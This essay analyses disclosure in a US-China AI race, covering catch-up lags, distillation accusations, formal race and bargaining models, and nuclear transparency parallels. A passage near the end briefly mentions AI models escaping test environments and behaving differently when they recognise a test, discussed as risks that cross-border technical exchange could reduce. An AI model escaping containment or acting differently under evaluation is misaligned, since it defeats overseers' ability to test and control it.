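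In February 2024, seven months before o1-preview appeared, DeepSeek published the training algorithm it later used for R1, so it had begun this line of work before OpenAI's announcement. DeepSeek probably learned from OpenAI's success that spending more on this work would bring results. This is closer to the second case in the invented example than to the first. Outsiders dispute DeepSeek's claims about how little its training cost, but that doesn't affect these dates.

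Others can also learn a technique from a disclosure. DeepSeek published R1's method along with its weights, and within weeks researchers elsewhere had reproduced the main effect in small models.

Broader estimates of the lag fall in the same range. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. A few months earlier, it had put the lag of open-weight models, which anyone may download, at about three months. In December 2025, the British government's AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to eight months for open models. These figures differ partly because they compare different groups of models. All of them measure from a model's release, but developers have their models for some time before that, so the lag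 behind what the leading laboratories hold privately is longer. The estimates also cannot show how much followers learned from disclosures and how much they would have worked out anyway.

Some followers may have used a more direct route, *distillation*, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it gains some of the same abilities. In February 2026 the American developer Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this to its Claude models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

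DeepSeek had already responded to a similar accusation from OpenAI. When *Nature* published the R1 paper in September 2025, DeepSeek denied deliberately training R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models but acknowledged that its web data might include text those models had generated. Anthropic's figures come from its own records, and it competes with the companies it accused. The figures also don't measure how much those companies gained. A few thousand well-chosen examples can teach a model a narrow skill, while millions of routine ones may add little.

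A rival needs only a user account to distill a model, so a state that stopped publishing system cards and declaring its training runs would do nothing to prevent distillation. Developers can make it harder by checking who their customers are and by hiding the model's full reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1. If distillation explains much of how quickly rivals catch up, disclosure explains less of it.

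### Bostrom on the short run and the long run

Whether a state should worry about giving away techniques depends on how far ahead it looks. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished the short-term effects of openness from the long-term ones. He used "openness" mainly to mean releasing code promptly and publishing algorithms and ideas freely. He asked what would be good for the world, not for one state.

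He found that openness is mostly beneficial in the short run. Anyone can copy software at almost no cost, so releasing it lets more people use what already exists. He expected this effect to be small because so much was already public.

The effects are harder to predict over a period long enough for new research. If a law or custom required developers to share everything, they might invest less in ideas that competitors could take, but sharing would also spare researchers from duplicating each other's work. Bostrom's best guess was that a single developer's choice to be more open would speed up progress, especially in basic research, while a general rule could either speed it up or slow it down.

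His main worry was about the long run, when developers come close to building systems at or above human level. If everyone has the same algorithms, competitors differ only in computing power and data, and the race becomes closer. In his example, making such a system safe takes six months of extra work after it is otherwise finished. A developer with a long lead could do that work and stay ahead. But if its closest rival were only 130 days behind, as DeepSeek was in 2024, the developer would lose its lead before the safety work was done.

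By the same reasoning, as laboratories share their techniques more widely, the outcome depends more on who has the most chips, and the kind of declaration in the example above becomes more valuable to a rival relative to other disclosures.

Bostrom allowed that openness might be only a small disadvantage in the early years, because ideas published long before the critical stage would have spread by then anyway. A project could therefore start open and close later. But he noted that this weakens one of the best arguments for openness, since a developer that can close whenever it likes can't credibly promise to share the benefits. Large AI companies routinely published their methods when he was writing, but by the time of o1, OpenAI was announcing its achievement while keeping the technique secret.

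He thought openness about safety techniques was clearly good, provided that it didn't spill over into other kinds of openness. Human feedback shows how hard that condition can be to meet. He welcomed openness about goals and about how a project is governed, since competitors who expect to share in a rival's success have less reason to cut corners. He had mixed views on openness about capabilities and expected progress, because it helps societies plan and supervise developers but in some models makes the race worse.

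A post published by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with risks from technology, divides the subject more simply into technical information, such as papers and code, and strategic information, such as goals and timelines. According to the post, Bostrom considered openness about strategic information beneficial in both the short and the long run. That fits what he wrote about goals but leaves out his doubts about openness on capabilities and forecasts, the strategic information a rival government most wants. Bostrom expected openness about capabilities to help a government see when and where to step in if it wanted control of its own country's leading projects. A foreign government could use the same information to decide when to act against those projects.

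## Does knowing how close a rival is make an AI race more dangerous?

Bostrom worried that openness would narrow the gap between competitors. Disclosure can also change how they behave by revealing the size of the gap, even if the gap stays the same. In several formal models, whether that knowledge makes a race more or less dangerous depends mainly on how much a small lead is worth.

### A race that the best score always wins

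The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score always wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster that ruins everyone.

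A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its *enmity* if a rival wins safely. At an enmity of 1, losing to a safe rival is as bad as a disaster. The number *μ* measures how much capability matters. When *μ* is large, most gaps between teams are too wide to close by cutting safety.

Armstrong and colleagues then compared three states of knowledge. In the first, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. With two teams, each has an even chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, but adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the half of cases it would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance when safety equals *μ* divided by twice the enmity. If that figure is above 1, teams choose full safety.

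If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the most risk, because they are probably behind. If everyone knows everything, only the gap matters. With full enmity, a leader who is 0.3 ahead can keep a safety of 0.3, since a follower with no precautions at all could only draw level, and its win would bring certain disaster. The formulas for two teams give these risks of disaster:

| Importance of capability (*μ*) | Enmity | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
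|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The last two columns differ because a reckless winner arises under different conditions in each. When capabilities are private, a reckless winner must be weak, which means both teams must be weak, and this quickly becomes rare as *μ* grows. When capabilities are public, the two teams need only be close in capability, which happens more often. Armstrong and colleagues called this "the curse of too much information". They also noted the exception in the last row, where public knowledge is safer than private when enmity is lower and capability has little weight.

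They also warned that secrecy can hinder the trust that an agreement needs. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) added such an agreement to the model, with firms pledging part of any enormous profit to good causes. If firms pledge half the prize to causes that they all value fully, the enmity halves, and a lead of 0.3 then supports a safety of 0.6. Bova and colleagues found that firms often had more reason to join once they knew each other's capabilities.

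In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought real AI researchers were close to the first condition, since nobody knew which route would lead to powerful AI. Developers today test their models constantly and know a lot about their own position, so the useful comparison is between private and public knowledge.

### Adding luck

In that model the better score wins even if it is better by a hair. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced this with a contest in which luck plays a part. Two states have capabilities *x* and choose safety *s*, and their performance is *k* = *x* − *s*. The first state's chance of winning is

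*P* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂)</sup>).

Here *m* is *decisiveness*, or how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. At *m* = 0, each state is equally likely to win, and as *m* approaches infinity, the model reduces to Armstrong's. The first state's expected payoff is *P* × *s*₁ + (1 − *P*) × (1 − *η*) × *s*₂, where *η* is enmity.

Suppose two equally capable states with full enmity both choose a safety of 0.9. Each has a 50% chance of winning and a payoff of 0.45. If one of them cuts its safety to 0.7 when *m* = 1, its chance of winning rises only to 55%, and its payoff falls to 0.385. When *m* = 10, the same cut raises its chance to 88% and its payoff to 0.617. The cut increases its payoff only when *m* is above about 2.9.

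The rival can make the same calculation. Equal states with full enmity stop cutting safety when it reaches 2/*m*. At *m* = 1 this exceeds the maximum level of safety, so both keep full safety even though each knows they are equal. At *m* = 10 it is 0.2. Each state still wins half the time, but 80% of wins end in disaster, and its expected payoff has dropped to 0.10.

Now let one state have a lead that both know about. Solving the model for *m* = 10 and full enmity gives:

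| Known lead | Leader's safety | Follower's safety | Leader's chance of winning | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 50% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.13 | 80% | 58% |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 89% | 18% |

Almost all the improvement comes from the leader. With full enmity, the follower stays reckless because it gains nothing from the leader's success, but it seldom wins. If enmity is lower, the follower also becomes more careful as the leader does.

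Public knowledge therefore lowers the risk when the gap is wide and raises it when the gap is narrow. Averaging over all the gaps that chance could produce, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information is less risky than private information except when decisiveness is high. In their plotted example, with *μ* = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public information becomes the riskier of the two at *m* = 6. Leaving both states ignorant even of their own capabilities is never riskier than private information.

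The switch happens because states that know they are evenly matched respond strongly to *m*. When luck matters more, cutting corners helps them less, so they quickly restore their precautions. A weak state that doesn't know its rival's capability still fears that it is far behind, so it restores its precautions more slowly.

### The fear of a German bomb

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the wartime atomic bomb project to illustrate the danger of private information. The United States didn't know how far Germany had got. Edward Teller, a physicist on the project, feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that this was very improbable, but some worry remained until the first test. Albert Einstein had urged President Roosevelt to act in 1939. In 1947 Newsweek quoted him as saying he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known the Germans would fail.

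Accurate information about Germany would probably have eased the pressure, as the model suggests for a wide gap. But good news about Germany didn't stop the project. The first test took place in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, and by then the United States had other reasons to finish.

The same project shows how decisiveness might rise. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed and officials could forecast a completion date. By 1944 the project was using 0.4% of American output. Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret this as states racing harder once they could see what extra effort would achieve. But the United States had also entered the war in the meantime, so the effects of the two can't be separated in this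 case.

Their other cases fit less well. Their example of a small hidden gap is South Africa, which secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990 without setting off a race, but six bombs hardly put it close to either superpower. Their example of a small visible gap is the space race after Sputnik, the first satellite, though they concede that it was less dangerous than many other races. Their example of a large hidden gap is the missile gap of the late 1950s, when Soviet boasts led Washington to believe it was far behind.

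Racing may itself promote secrecy, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues. If so, the most hostile races in history will tend to be the most secret, so comparing them with open races can't show that secrecy made them dangerous.

### An experiment with 338 people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired online participants, each playing a company in an AI race, and analysed the choices of 338 of them. In every round, both players chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. The unsafe choice also earned the player more immediately, whatever the rival did.

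After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. When the game ended, the player who had gone further won a prize. A winner who had chosen unsafe development could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of unsafe rounds, to a maximum of 60% or 90% depending on the group. The researchers later added a group with a maximum of 10%.

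The data supported neither of the two main predictions registered in advance. Players facing the 90% ceiling chose unsafe development as often as those facing the 60% ceiling, and players' taste for risk did not predict their choices.

The paper's title refers to results from exploratory analysis, in which researchers look for patterns they had not committed to testing. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development right after their rival did, and in the simpler regressions a rival's unsafe move more than doubled the odds. In the regression the researchers had planned beforehand, the effect fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.057).

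The evidence on falling behind is weaker. The estimated effect was statistically significant in one specification (*p* = 0.048) but not in another (*p* = 0.113), and it applies to players after a round in which both had chosen safely. The estimate has the opposite sign for players who had just made an unsafe choice.

The experiment can't show whether public knowledge makes races more dangerous, because every player could always see the rival's progress and last move. A setback also hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas the models concern a disaster that harms everyone. The results do suggest that people respond to a rival's conduct as well as its position. If governments do too, a state that discloses how carefully it tests its systems could lead rivals to take more care or less, depending on what the disclosure shows.

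### When rivals can slow down together

In the models so far, each side moves only once. Real governments could slow down, watch whether the rival does the same, and speed up again if it doesn't. That makes information about the rival more useful, because a government can't respond to restraint it can't see.

The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh study this question in two papers about firms, and think their results may also apply to the United States and China. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), each firm can permanently stop developing the technology. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop before the technology passes a certain level of danger, because a firm that stops at that point knows its rival will notice and then want to stop too. If firms find out too slowly, racing forever can become self-enforcing, and disaster is then certain.

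Faster news doesn't always help, though. When each firm is only moderately confident that its rival is rational, better monitoring means each loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. An improvement can therefore rule out the outcome in which both stop at once, and only a larger improvement makes it possible again.

In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can change speed at any time, and a disaster becomes possible when AI capabilities outrun safety research. Each firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival releases a model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that full speed raises a firm's profits by 20% a year and lowers its rival's by 10%, that firms discount the future at 30% a year, and that safety research advances at half of full speed. Their formula then gives the longest delay at which both firms can keep to the pace of safety research:

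| Yearly risk of disaster once AI outruns safety | Longest delay |
|---|---|
| 5% or less | None: the firms race |
| 6% | About 10 months |
| 8% | About 3.5 years |
| 10% or more | Any delay |

Hidden progress matters only when the danger is serious enough for restraint but not so serious that a firm would hold back whatever its rival was hiding. The calls for restraint in 2026 suggest that some developers think the danger has reached that level. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed slowing frontier AI development, and the heads of several other American AI firms soon supported him. If the same logic holds between governments, a rule that shortens how long a state can keep a new model secret could make restraint easier, even though it would also show each side how close the other is.

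*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), adds that states may fear a catastrophe more than losing. In its model, each state either pauses or races, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. When two states are nearly level, both race unless they think a catastrophe would be very damaging. When one is ahead, it may pause while the follower races to overtake it. Uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible makes a pause easier to sustain. By the same reasoning, an announcement that proves it possible would make a pause harder.

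### Attacking the leader

A follower that learns it is far behind can race, give up or try to stop the leader by force. It could sabotage the leader's data centres or, at worst, start a war before the leader's advantage becomes permanent. The race models leave out the use of force, so in them a wide, visible gap makes a race safer.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines the danger from the American side. Some writers believe that a sufficiently advanced AI could give one country a *decisive strategic advantage*, the ability to impose its will on all others indefinitely. Patell and Guest doubt that this is technically possible, since the country would have to neutralise its rivals' nuclear forces. But a rival that believed it was possible might still attack. Researchers disagree widely about how likely such an attack is. Patell and Guest put Dan Hendrycks and his coauthors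 at the high end and a group led by Burdette at the low end.

When a rival is expected to finish may matter as much as the size of the lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model by Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe in which a strong state watches a weaker one build a new weapon. The estimated completion date predicts a preventive attack better than the existence of the programme does. A state that declares the start and size of a training run gives its rivals evidence for that estimate.

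Patell and Guest list three things a rival may doubt: that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, and that the United States would use it to destroy the rival's independence. Suppose, for illustration, that the rival puts these at 50%, 50% and 40%, so it sees a 10% danger of losing its independence. If a disclosure convinces it that the United States is on course, the danger doubles to 20%. Washington could bring it back to 10% by persuading the rival that the chance of the United States using its advantage this way was 20% instead of 40%.

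They therefore propose that the United States show restraint. It could send *costly signals*, which a rival believes because a state that didn't mean them would lose too much by sending them. A president might publicly promise to respect other countries' sovereignty, and breaking that promise would do some damage to the country's reputation. Developers could write the same limit into the rules that govern how their models behave. More ambitious measures would make an attack technically difficult, but many depend on technology that doesn't exist.

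Patell and Guest admit that such signals face two problems. A government that secretly planned to dominate the world would give up almost anything in the meantime to look harmless. And a government that was sincere today could be replaced, or change its mind once it held so much power. They think restraint would not fully reassure a rival that was certain of both American dominance and American hostility, but could help reassure one that had doubts.

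Other proposals rely on the threat of attack to keep the peace. Fudenberg and Koh cite two, one from Hendrycks and his coauthors and one from the AI Futures Project, in which the United States and China would hold each other back by threatening to sabotage or destroy data centres. Such a threat deters only if each side can tell when the other is getting too far ahead.

### Which assumptions fit AI in 2026?

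In a plain-language summary of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager advised readers not to rely too much on any one model, including their own. Several of the assumptions above fit AI badly.

Safety work can improve performance, although the basic race models assume that each unit of safety reduces performance by one unit. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, made AI systems both safer and more useful. When safety work also improves the product, a close race gives developers less reason to drop it.

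The models also allow only the winner to cause a disaster, but several companies in several countries now release powerful systems. Emery-Xu and colleagues tested a version in which the loser's precautions also affect the risk. Risk rose in all three knowledge conditions, including public knowledge, because each state gained less from its own precautions and so took fewer.

Rivals can test each other's released models but not internal ones, so they know roughly how close they were some months ago. This partial knowledge may be a problem, because rivals can learn that the race is close without learning whether the other side has slowed down.

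Decisiveness matters most, and nobody has measured it for AI. DeepSeek followed OpenAI by 130 days, which suggests that decisiveness is low, since a lead in one generation of models did not end the race. But Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a technology improves on an existing one and developers know what more resources will buy, as is true of much of the work on larger models. Patell and Guest also take seriously the idea that a small lead could grow by itself once AI speeds up AI research. A state might even cut corners only because it thought its rival believed a small lead could grow this way.

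Both views could be right at different times. If decisiveness is low now and rises as developers approach systems that improve themselves, disclosing capabilities would reduce risk at first and increase it later. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect this pattern in technology races generally. A government that agreed to regular declarations in the early period would later have to either continue them after they had become dangerous or stop them and alarm its rival.

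## Why do leading and trailing states value the same disclosure differently?

Suppose the United States and China each disclose the same ten facts about their AI programmes, such as chip totals, site locations and the size of recent training runs. Chinese analysts already know eight of the American facts from company accounts, planning records and the press, while American analysts know only three of the Chinese ones. The United States learns seven new facts and China learns two. These numbers are invented, but the same problem came up in 1955, when Moscow rejected President Eisenhower's "Open Skies" proposal for mutual aerial photography, which would have revealed far more to the Americans than to the Soviets.

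A state that is weaker as well as more secretive has another reason to withhold information, because a rival could use it to attack that state. China has made this argument most fully about its nuclear weapons.

### Why China declares intentions before numbers

China has never published the size of its nuclear arsenal. Wu Riqiang, a Chinese nuclear scholar, argued that a very small arsenal deters because the enemy can't be sure that a surprise attack would destroy all of it, provided that this uncertainty is high enough. Wu estimated China's stockpile at around 290 warheads, when the American stockpile held 3,800 and the Russian stockpile 4,350.

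An invented example shows how a declaration could reduce that uncertainty. An attacker has located 20 enemy missiles and would have a 95% chance of destroying each. If there are no others, it has a 36% chance of destroying them all (0.95 to the power of 20). It thinks there is a 50% chance that more missiles are hidden, so it puts its chance of complete success at 18%. The defender then truthfully declares a total of 20. If the attacker believes this, its estimate doubles to 36%, although the defender hasn't revealed a single location. A state with 400 missiles could publish the total and every location, and at the same 95% chance per missile, the chance of losing all of them would be about one in 800 million.

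Defense Priorities, an American think tank, notes that small or less developed arsenals can tempt an enemy to strike first, and that American leaders seriously considered such an attack early in the Cold War.

Official Chinese texts accordingly put transparency about intentions ahead of transparency about capabilities. In its 2025 white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, China's State Council Information Office wrote that "transparency in intentions and policies is of the most practical significance". It was referring to China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), called that promise "the most practical measure of transparency" and warned that inappropriate transparency can undermine stability. Beijing wants each state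 to decide for itself what to disclose. At the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the Chinese delegation rejected any "one size fits all" answer and asked for voluntary, equal measures that did not compromise national security.

China does share some operational facts. It has an agreement with Russia on missile launch notifications, and in September 2024 it warned several countries before firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific. Rust (2025) explains in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* that China has resisted going further because its strategists think most other risk-reduction measures offer little to a country that has already promised not to strike first, and would only make its ability to retaliate less secure.

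### The American objection

American governments have complained about this position for years. In 2010 Washington objected to the secrecy about the "pace and scope" of China's programme and about its strategy and doctrine, as quoted in Watching America's *Transparency Conceals Fear* (2010). Christopher Yeaw, a senior State Department official, called China's nuclear expansion "mysterious and opaque" in his *Statement by the United States to the NPT Review Conference* (2026). Two days later he said the United States publishes its defence strategies, a national report on its treaty obligations and figures for its stockpile, most recently for September 2023. He asked the other nuclear powers for commitment "not just with words, but with action".

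The American case is strongest where it distinguishes a promise from an arsenal. A government can drop a no-first-use promise in an afternoon without anyone outside knowing, but an arsenal takes years to build, so its size limits what a government can do whatever it intends. The American list is not much of a sacrifice, though, because a state with thousands of warheads loses almost nothing by publishing the total.

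Secrecy has also had disadvantages for China. *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (Cheng, 2026) reports that uncertainty about the arsenal has led some American officials to assume the worst, including that Beijing has abandoned no-first-use and wants parity with the United States. *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider, 2026) quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, as saying in 2025 that China had "outpaced every previous estimate that we've made". Planners who have underestimated a rival several times will probably add a margin to their next estimate.

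Those estimates also show a difference between the two societies. American law requires the Pentagon to report on Chinese military power every year, while China publishes nothing equivalent about the United States. Erickson (2025) highlighted the December 2025 edition's count of warheads in the "low 600s" through 2024, from which Beijing could see how much Washington had found out.

An arsenal of 600 is also harder to destroy in one attack than an arsenal of 290, which weakens the original reason for secrecy. According to Rust, Wu argued in 2025 that China might now feel secure enough to take part in risk reduction. No agreement had followed by the next spring, and the NPT conference ended in May 2026 without a consensus document. According to the Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle*, the United States focused on China's build-up, while China and Russia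 regretted that Washington had not negotiated a successor to New START, the US-Russian treaty that expired that February.

### What American and Chinese developers publish

Chinese AI companies publish more than American ones about how they build their models but less about the risks, although China's nuclear secrecy makes it look like the more closed country in every field.

| | Leading American developers | Leading Chinese developers |
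|---|---|---|
| **Model weights** | Mostly kept private; OpenAI's gpt-oss (August 2025) and Meta's Llama models were exceptions | Often released, as with DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi models |
| **Training methods** | Little detail about the strongest models | Detailed technical papers |
| **Chips used in training** | Seldom given for flagship models | Sometimes given |
| **Safety frameworks** | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta publish them | Few from companies in 2025; the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published one that July |
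| **Tests for dangerous abilities** | Long system cards, including tests on biological weapons and hacking | Mostly performance scores in 2025, with some safety tests |

DeepSeek reported that training V3, the base model for R1, took 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, or about 57 days. In 2023, OpenAI had refused to give the equivalent figures for GPT-4, citing competition and safety. DeepSeek volunteered the kind of number that states would report in an intergovernmental declaration, although its figure covered one training run and left out earlier experiments.

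American companies publish more about the dangers of their models than Chinese companies do. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, reported trials of whether the model helped people plan to acquire biological weapons. DeepSeek added a safety evaluation when it published its R1 paper in *Nature* that September, but the company had no published policy comparable to the American safety frameworks. Chinese developers give their regulator security assessments before they launch public chatbots, but the regulator doesn't publish them, so foreign governments learn less about Chinese testing than Beijing does.

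The difference over weights continued into 2026, when outsiders could download Kimi K3 but not Anthropic's Mythos. Commercial position explains much of it. A company behind the leader gains users by giving its model away and loses little, because the leader has less to learn from it. The leader would be giving away the product it sells. But American companies often announce what their models can do, which has effects abroad. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that after Anthropic released Mythos in April 2026, its ability to carry out cyberattacks raised concern at high levels in Washington and Beijing.

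These habits make a fair exchange hard to define. Chinese companies have already disclosed many of their training methods, and American companies many of their test results, so exchanging either would require more new disclosure from one side. A count of each country's chips would hurt Beijing more than Washington, because it would show Washington how well American export controls were working.

### Stafford and Trager's bargain

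A leader could instead share discoveries in return for a follower giving up the race. Stafford and Trager (2022) modelled this bargain in *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper named after the International Atomic Energy Agency.

In the model, two states collect AI discoveries one at a time, and one of them starts ahead. In each period a state can pay for research, which may produce a discovery and may cause an accident that harms both. The states split the benefit of any discovery they both have, and the leader keeps the whole benefit of any discovery only it has. Any new discovery at the frontier may be "transformative AI", which ends the race. From then on, the winner gains something in every period and the loser suffers a loss.

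Under the bargain, the follower stops its research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it shares an older one with the follower, so the gap between them stays the same. If either breaks the bargain, both return to racing permanently.

In the main worked example, a discovery is worth 0.9 a period. A leader that shares it gives up half of that, 0.45 a period, which adds up to 9 over time if the future is discounted at 5% a period. Winning the race brings 1 a period and losing it brings a loss of 4, so the difference of 5 a period is worth 100 at the same discount rate. The leader will give up 9 for each discovery it shares only if the follower has a real chance of winning the race.

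| Leader's head start | Follower | Leader | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | Prefers to race, because it may overtake | Would share | Race |
| 2 discoveries | Would stop | Would share | Bargain |
| 3 or more | Would stop | Prefers to keep its discoveries | Race |

If losing lowers a state's payoff by only 1 per period, the leader refuses to share at any gap. Higher stakes make a deal easier because the leader is more afraid of a close follower. When the everyday value of AI is low, a follower that is far behind gives up without any deal. When that value is very high, neither side will hold back enough for a deal at any gap.

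Paying the follower to stay out of the race often works less well than sharing discoveries with it. A follower that accepts money and does no research falls further behind, until the leader no longer needs to pay. If the follower foresees this, it refuses at the start. Shared discoveries keep it close enough to threaten to rejoin the race, and that threat makes the leader's promise credible.

Stafford and Trager also modeled cases in which one side can cheat unseen. When the follower can research in secret, the deal survives if transformative AI is far off or if accidents are likely or damaging. When the leader can hide its discoveries, it has to share one at fixed intervals. If the leader happens to have nothing new to share, it looks like it is cheating, and the deal collapses.

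Stafford and Trager's historical case is the NPT. The first American and Soviet drafts only barred other countries from getting the bomb. Those countries, several of which could have built one within about ten years, insisted on a promise of civilian nuclear technology, and the superpowers added it in 1967 and 1968. Some historians doubt that Washington saw this as a bargain. Stafford and Trager also cite evidence that countries receiving civilian help became more likely to seek weapons.

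AI would be a harder case than nuclear technology. Reactors and bombs share much of their science, but inspectors can tell them apart, whereas a method for training a useful model may also help to build a dangerous one. Nobody can count how many discoveries separate two countries, either, so the nearest substitute is benchmark scores. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated in October 2026 that the best Chinese models trailed American ones by about 3%, down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). If that trend reflects the real gap, China is approaching the point at which a follower would rather race than accept a deal.

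Sharing can also backfire. In a related model from *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a moderately hostile follower does not use a risky technology until it catches up with the leader, so helping it catch up would lead it to use the technology sooner.

### Insight, silence and suspicion

Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, thinks Washington gains from dialogue with Beijing. At a public event in July 2026, she said dialogue is "how we get visibility into where China is going", including its successes and failures. She asked whether Americans wanted to lose the chance to understand Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Her argument gives Washington a good reason to attend, but it also gives Beijing, which can read her public remarks, a good reason to say little.

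Others think the leading state should reveal as little as possible. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essays *Situational Awareness* that American laboratories were failing to protect the algorithmic secrets their lead depended on. Washington's accusations of distillation have strengthened that view, although revealing less wouldn't stop distillation. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that on 8 September 2026 three US agencies formally accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to extract the abilities of American models. China called the charge groundless.

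China, for its part, suspects American motives. It has objected to AI safety measures that could restrict its ability to catch up. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, told Lim and Kok that China sees the main problem as an American "zero sum" mindset, meaning a wish to widen the gap. The arms control white paper contains a similar complaint about rules that keep developing countries from using new technology. If the United States, which restricts chip sales to China, asks for chip totals, China is bound to see the request as part of an effort to hold it back.

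Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University was more hopeful about the incident channel. He thinks it requires only that both sides recognise a shared vulnerability, not that they trust each other first. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, proposed "selective sharing", starting with limited information about incidents and with cases already public. Both ideas fit the Chinese preference for voluntary steps, and neither involves disclosing the facts on which the two countries are most unequal.

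### When the leader still gains

A leader gains most clearly by sharing knowledge that prevents accidents abroad. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, suggested technical exchanges on how to build test environments that a model cannot escape, and on models that behave differently when they recognise a test. If a Chinese system escaped its test environment, it could damage American networks, so better Chinese containment would protect Americans too. The leader should still hold back details that show how to defeat its safeguards.

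A leading state can also gain from disclosing what its rival will soon know anyway, if it gets something in return. Epoch AI estimates that China lags the United States by seven months, which puts a rough limit on how long an American achievement stays exclusive. A technique that would take a rival years to find is worth keeping secret unless the rival offers, in exchange, restraint that the leader can check.

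The United States would gain from a straight exchange of chip totals, so China is unlikely to accept one. Washington would have to offer something more, most obviously easier access to chips, but that would also help China catch up. In November 2026, Washington instead tightened its restrictions on that access.

Wu's argument about warheads suggests that as Chinese models and computing sites become harder to cripple, Beijing would risk less by declaring them. By then, though, the American lead may be small enough that Washington is more reluctant to disclose than Beijing.

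## When does a state gain by overstating or understating its AI capabilities?

Leading and trailing states value the same honest disclosure differently, but neither has to be honest. A state can overstate its capabilities to frighten a rival or understate them to be left alone. The rival knows this, so it discounts what it hears.

### Why rivals can't simply ask

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon imagined two states bargaining over $100. If they fight, each has an even chance of taking everything and each pays $20 in costs. War is therefore worth $30 to each, and both would prefer any split that gives them more than that. But if both feel sure of winning, each values war at $80, and no split of the $100 can satisfy them both. Rational states would reach the same estimate of their chances if they pooled what they knew, so Fearon asked what stops them from doing so.

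His answer is that each state also wants a good deal. If state A will demand less when state B claims to be strong, B will make that claim whether or not it is true, so A learns nothing from it. Game theorists call such costless statements *cheap talk*. A learns something only from costly signals, such as mobilising troops, signing alliances or making public promises that voters will punish leaders for breaking. These signals can be dangerous because many work by creating a real risk of war.

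In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. The Japanese knew how much their army had improved and had better intelligence on the other side. Japan might have won concessions by convincing Russia of its strength, but Russia would not have believed a mere announcement, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning less likely.

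Robert Jervis drew a related distinction in his 1970 book *The Logic of Images in International Relations*. A *signal* is something a state can easily say or do whatever the truth is. An *index* is evidence that is too difficult to fake or, according to *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics*, too closely tied to what the actor is to be faked. A minister's speech about AI is a signal, while a test score for a model that anyone can run is closer to an index. But once a state knows which index its rival relies on, it has a reason to tamper with that index.

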